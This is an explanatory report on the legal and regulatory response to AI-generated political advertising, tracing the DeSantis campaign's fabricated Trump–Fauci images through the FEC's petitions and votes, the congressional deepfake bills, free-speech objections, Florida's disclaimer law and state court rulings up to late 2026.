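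Sponsors' explanations in 2026 resemble those of 2023. Front Line Action, a super PAC, showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, playing an invented board game with cards such as "Death to America". The group said that the advertisement was "grounded in El-Sayed's own public statements" and in documented reporting on him and his associates. Like Wolking, it defended a false scene by claiming that the scene stood for something true. Unlike the DeSantis video, the advertisement included written and spoken notices that it was made partly with AI. In Pennsylvania, the Republican Stacy Garrity made disclosure part of the attack by having an AI version of Governor Josh Shapiro credit data centers for the advertisement.

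Others give a more practical reason. Republicans told Axios that AI advertisements are cheaper and easier to make (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026). Some operatives warned of a backlash, saying most voters can now tell what is real. The experiments on recent image generators give little support to the idea that voters can tell, and the evidence on party ratings gives campaigns little reason to fear a backlash.

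Objections continue, but they still come mainly from the targets. Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, called for the removal of a deepfake of himself, and Shapiro's spokesman denounced Garrity's advertisement. Trump's administration regularly uses AI imagery in its own communications, which Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology told PolitiFact is "a really normalizing force". Vance, who had called the Fauci images unacceptable, is vice president in that administration.

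Clearer labelling would resolve the complaint about secrecy, but perhaps not the one about deception. A researcher told The Express Tribune (2026) that research suggests disclaimers do not stop false advertisements from persuading voters. Ridout likewise warned that people may recognize that an advertisement is AI-generated and still absorb its misinformation.

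## Did any law forbid the video, and what did lawmakers do with the example?

Probably no law forbade the video. As late as September 2024, no federal statute or regulation specifically addressed AI in political campaigns, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024). The closest federal prohibition was 52 U.S.C. 30124(a), which bars a candidate for federal office, or the candidate's employee or agent, from fraudulently misrepresenting himself as "speaking or writing or otherwise acting for or on behalf of" another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party.

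The video easily meets some of these conditions. DeSantis was a candidate for federal office, his campaign ran the account, and pictures of Trump kissing Fauci would hurt Trump among Republican voters. Fraud is harder to show, because the campaign never said whether it knew the pictures were fake. The main obstacle is the requirement about acting "for or on behalf of" a rival, because readers would not have thought that a post from DeSantis War Room came from Trump.

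### Two readings of "acting for"

Public Citizen, the consumer group that had asked DeSantis to take the video down, thought the offence could cover deepfakes anyway. In *Petition for Rulemaking to Clarify that the Law Against "Fraudulent Misrepresentation"* (2023), the group argued that a campaign faking a rival's words or actions is speaking or acting "for" that rival and hiding that the real speaker is an opponent. It exempted parody and anything with a sufficiently prominent AI disclaimer, since neither deceives voters.

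This reading suits a cloned voice better than a picture of a hug. Someone who hears an imitation of Trump believes Trump is speaking, so the imitator has concealed who the speaker is. The Fauci pictures are false evidence about Trump that his opponent offered openly, and they contain no message from him. The reading would cover them only if "acting for" Trump meant "making it look as if Trump acted", and people rarely use the phrase that way.

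The opposing view is that the offence covers only pretending to be another campaign, not other lies. Sean Cooksey, the Republican who chaired the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in 2024, defended this view in *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey* with examples from the commission's past cases. In the 2000 election, the campaign of a Republican congressional candidate in California sent a letter on the letterhead of "Orange County Democrats" that attacked her Democratic opponent. The only sign of its true source was very small print on the back flap of the envelope, and the FEC found reason to believe that the campaign had broken the law. But in 1993 the commission cleared a satirical mailer that attributed false statements to a candidate, because a disclaimer identified the real sender. In 2014 it cleared a website that attacked a candidate without suggesting that he ran it.

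The DeSantis video is much more like the mailer and the website than like the letter. Cooksey thought deepfakes of an opponent were closer to defamation, which is a matter for state courts.

Trevor Potter, a former Republican chairman of the FEC, disagreed. He told a Senate hearing in September 2023 that a candidate who used AI to create "a completely false image and statement by an opponent" would violate existing law (Senate Rules Committee transcript, *AI and the Future of Our Elections*, 2023). But Potter was talking about an image together with a statement, and the Fauci pictures have no statement. He also wanted the FEC to write a rule making the point explicit, which suggests he expected others to doubt it.

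The narrower reading fits the words and the precedents better, but nobody has tested it on this video. According to Cooksey, the FEC had not considered any enforcement case involving AI when it closed the matter in September 2024.

Public Citizen acknowledged that even its own reading would leave a large gap, because the offence applies only to candidates and their employees or agents. The imitation of Trump's voice that Never Back Down broadcast in July 2023 comes closer to "speaking for" him than the images of him hugging Fauci do, but a super PAC made it.

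### What the FEC did

Public Citizen first petitioned the FEC on 16 May 2023, almost three weeks before the video. On 22 June the commission split 3–3 on whether to invite public comment on the petition. Evers-Hillstrom's *AI-Generated Deepfake Campaign Ads Escape Regulators' Scrutiny* reported that the split followed party lines and cited the DeSantis video as a recent example. Republican commissioner Allen Dickerson said the FEC had no jurisdiction and that the petitioners "should take this up with Congress". Democrats replied that public comments could have helped settle that question. The Republicans also objected that the petition didn't name the regulation it wanted to amend.

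The second petition, filed on 13 July, cited the regulation and added two examples: the DeSantis images and a cloned voice used against a candidate for mayor of Chicago. On the same day, members of Congress sent the FEC a letter, published by Senator Luján's office (2023), urging it to reconsider. The signatories were all Democrats except Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them. The letter did not mention the video.

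This time the commission voted 6–0 to invite comment. According to Roll Call's *Effort to regulate 'deepfake' political ads moves forward*, Dickerson was still not convinced that the FEC had the power to act. He said that airbrushing a photograph by hand, "if intended to deceive", would already violate the statute. He presumably meant airbrushing that helps someone pose as acting for another candidate, since he had just described the law as a ban on doing that. Without that context, his remark would seem to make the Fauci pictures illegal.

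The FEC received more than 2,000 comments and took over a year to decide. Torchinsky and Roberts (2024) give the final vote counts in *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*. Their law firm had filed comments questioning the FEC's authority.

| Date | Question before the FEC | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2023 | Invite comment on the first petition | 3–3, so the motion failed |
| 10 August 2023 | Invite comment on the second petition | 6–0 in favour |
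| 19 September 2024 | Start writing rules on AI deepfakes | 3–1 against, with two abstentions |
| 19 September 2024 | Close the petition without new rules | 5–1 in favour |
| 19 September 2024 | Issue guidance on the existing law | 5–1 in favour |

Two Democrats and two Republicans drafted the guidance, *Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 U.S.C. 30124* (Broussard, Dickerson and colleagues, 2024). It describes the statute as "technology neutral", so a person can commit the offence with AI, a forged signature or any other means. The legal question is whether someone fraudulently claims to be acting for another candidate. Supporters of regulation could welcome the confirmation that using AI exempts nobody, though few people had argued that it did. On the disputed point, the guidance repeats the narrower test, under which the Fauci video still appears lawful. The guidance is not binding, and two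 of its drafters called it "a small piece of the puzzle" and hoped that Congress would do more (Lindenbaum and Broussard, 2024, *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard*).

Since then the FEC has been unable to revisit the question. It needs four of its six members to write rules or approve enforcement, and it has had too few since 1 May 2025, according to NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026). Two Republican commissioners had resigned and Trump had fired a Democrat, Ellen Weintraub. A third Republican left later that year, leaving only Broussard and Lindenbaum throughout the 2026 midterm campaign.

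On 1 December 2026 a Senate committee approved two Republican nominees to the Federal Election Commission on a party-line vote (Greenwood, 2026, in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). The full Senate expected to vote on the evening of 7 December, and Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, thought they would probably be confirmed. With its quorum restored, the commission would have more than 300 pending enforcement matters, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties.

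### The example in Congress

Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat who chaired the Senate Rules Committee, used the images to argue for a new law. She raised them twice at the hearing on 27 September 2023. She said of her bill, S. 2770, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, "This gets at the fake ad showing Donald Trump hugging Dr. Fauci." Her main Republican partner on the bill was Josh Hawley of Missouri.

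S. 2770 would have banned anyone, including campaigns and outside groups, from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated audio or visual media to influence a federal election. It made exceptions for parody, satire and news reporting, and it let the candidate shown in a deepfake sue. The bill would probably have covered the Fauci video. As Cooksey summarised it, the ban depended on distribution and did not mention payment, so it would have been little use to argue that the video was only a social media post.

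A plaintiff would still have had to prove that AI made the pictures and that the people who posted them knew they were deceptive. The campaign never admitted either. The forensic evidence for AI is good, but a defendant could have contested it. The bill would not have applied if someone had made the same pictures by hand.

Klobuchar and Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, introduced a second bill, S. 3875. It would have required an AI disclaimer on political advertisements "substantially generated" by AI, with exemptions for minor uses such as cropping and colour editing. It is less clear whether this bill would have covered the video, which was mostly genuine, because "substantially" could describe the whole advertisement or each picture in it. If the bill did apply, the campaign could have kept the pictures and added a label.

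On 31 July 2024 Klobuchar asked the Senate to pass both bills by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 2770* (2024) records her placing the video "in the New Hampshire primary on the Republican side". That is inaccurate, because DeSantis's national campaign account posted it more than seven months before New Hampshire voted. She may have confused it with a fake call she mentioned later in the exchange, which used Biden's voice to tell people in New Hampshire not to vote.

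Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the committee's senior Republican, objected to both bills, and neither became law.

### The free-speech objections

Fischer told the Senate that S. 2770 was too broad and that its vague terms would "inevitably chill" protected speech. She said it would prohibit advertisements made with common editing programs. Two witnesses at the 2023 hearing had made these objections in more detail.

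Ari Cohn, a lawyer at the technology policy group TechFreedom, pointed out that the First Amendment protects even false political speech. A law that restricts such speech because of its content must pass strict scrutiny, which means the government has to show that the law serves a compelling interest, is narrowly drawn and is the least restrictive way to achieve its end. Cohn thought a ban on AI deepfakes would fail this test because it would not cover older kinds of deception, such as the Romney campaign's selective editing of an Obama speech in 2012. He thought it would also restrict some valuable speech, because the gist of a technically false picture may be true. Never Back Down's spokesman had defended the Fauci images in much the same way, saying that Trump really had "embraced" Fauci.

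Cohn's preferred remedy was more speech. He said that people had quickly identified AI media in the current campaign, even when it was unlabeled. The Fauci video only partly supports this, because the correction came days after the post and nobody knows how many viewers saw the correction. Potter doubted that a denial could undo what voters believed they had seen.

Also at the hearing, Senator Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, cited a 2020 study in which 85% of viewers found deepfakes credible. Cohn responded with a 2021 study in which deepfakes affected people no more than other manipulated media did. Both findings can be true, since people may believe deepfakes and other manipulated media equally readily. The study Cohn cited supports treating the two alike, but it doesn't show that deepfakes are harmless.

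Neil Chilson, a researcher at Utah State University's Center for Growth and Opportunity, objected to regulating AI tools. He said phone cameras and editing software already use AI, so cautious lawyers would put a disclaimer on almost every advertisement and voters would learn nothing from the disclaimers. Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, asked whether software that made Biden look younger could break a law against inauthentic images, and Chilson thought it potentially could.

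Supporters replied that the word "materially" would exclude such cases. Minnesota's secretary of state, Steve Simon, said courts were well equipped to apply such a test. Potter thought the Constitution protects misinterpreting what opponents really said, but not inventing something they never said or did. By his test, the genuine clips in the DeSantis video are protected, however unfairly the campaign edited them, but the three embraces are not. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him, Cohn agreed in principle that the law could reach some knowing deception of this sort, but he didn't see how anyone could write a narrow enough statute.

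The Fauci pictures are an easy case for the supporters' test, since an invented kiss is not a cosmetic change. Chilson's complaint about tools is harder to answer, because the same pictures made by a skilled retoucher would have harmed Trump just as much. A law against all fabricated scenes, however they were made, would meet that complaint and remove the need to prove that AI was used. But it would also restrict more speech, so it would be harder to defend as narrow.

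### The law that DeSantis signed

On 26 April 2024, less than 11 months after the video, DeSantis approved a Florida law requiring AI disclaimers in political advertising. The state's Senate had passed it 32–0 (Florida Senate's *CS/HB 919*, 2024). The text, Florida Legislature's *An act relating to artificial intelligence use in political advertising* (2024), applies to an advertisement when three things are true:

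- It contains content that somebody made wholly or partly with generative AI.
- The content appears to show a real person doing something that did not happen.
- Somebody created the content with intent to injure a candidate or to deceive voters about a ballot issue.

If AI made the Fauci pictures, they fit this description closely, since it is hard to see why anyone would create them except to hurt Trump. The law would have required the video to carry the words "Created in whole or in part with the use of generative artificial intelligence (AI)", readable throughout and at least 4% of the frame's height. Omitting the disclaimer is a first-degree misdemeanour, and anyone may file a complaint with the state's elections commission.

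Florida's law took effect on 1 July 2024, so it could not apply to the video. Even if it had been in force, the campaign would have had two good defences. First, the act covers political advertisements, "electioneering communications" and "other miscellaneous" political advertisements. It has rules for internet communications, but it does not define a political advertisement, and Florida's election code elsewhere limits the term to a "paid expression". The claim that the video was "not an ad" was a weak political reply, but it could therefore have worked in a Florida court. Second, federal campaign finance law generally overrides state law on elections to federal office, and DeSantis was running for president.

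Klobuchar cited the Florida law in her speech for S. 3875, challenging her colleagues to say "that DeSantis signed a law that was unconstitutional" (Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 3875*, 2024). She had described the Fauci images minutes earlier without saying whose campaign posted them.

### The position in late 2026

Congress has still passed no law specific to AI political advertisements, but states have moved faster. Klobuchar counted 18 with laws on AI in elections in July 2024, and by June 2026 the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 with election deepfake laws, according to Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026). Of these, 28 required disclosure, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas banned certain deepfakes even if they carried a warning. *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind*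 (Curi and Deehan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for August, 29 states besides Massachusetts.

Many voters still have no such protection. Kansas and Missouri have no disclosure rule for AI advertisements, which ran in Kansas's 2026 US Senate race (Higginbotham, 2026, in *No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri*). Some state laws apply only shortly before an election. In 2024, Texas's ban covered the last 30 days, California's disclaimer requirement the last 60 and Minnesota's ban the last 90. None of the three would have covered a video posted in June 2023, seven months before the first Republican contest.

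Courts have begun to accept the free-speech objections. In August 2025, a federal judge in *Kohls v. Bonta* struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes for violating the First Amendment. The plaintiff had made a parody of Kamala Harris that imitated her voice. Elon Musk shared it, and Klobuchar had cited it as an example of why disclaimers were necessary.

In September 2026 Judge Susan Watters blocked Montana from enforcing its 2025 AI campaign ad law against a political committee and a former legislator, Dan Bartel (Lutey, 2026, in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*). The committee had used AI to add pride flags and preferred pronouns to photographs of candidates on its flyers. Watters accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest but found that the law restricted speech by content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored, according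 to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. Cohn predicted in 2023 that this kind of law would fail on the same ground.

Her order is preliminary and protects only the people who sued, so Montana can still enforce the law against others. The case for regulating the flyers was also weaker than it would be for the Fauci pictures, since a voter might take an added flag as a comment on a candidate's politics. But Watters objected to how the legislature drafted the law, so a state that used the same wording against a more deceptive picture would face the same objection.
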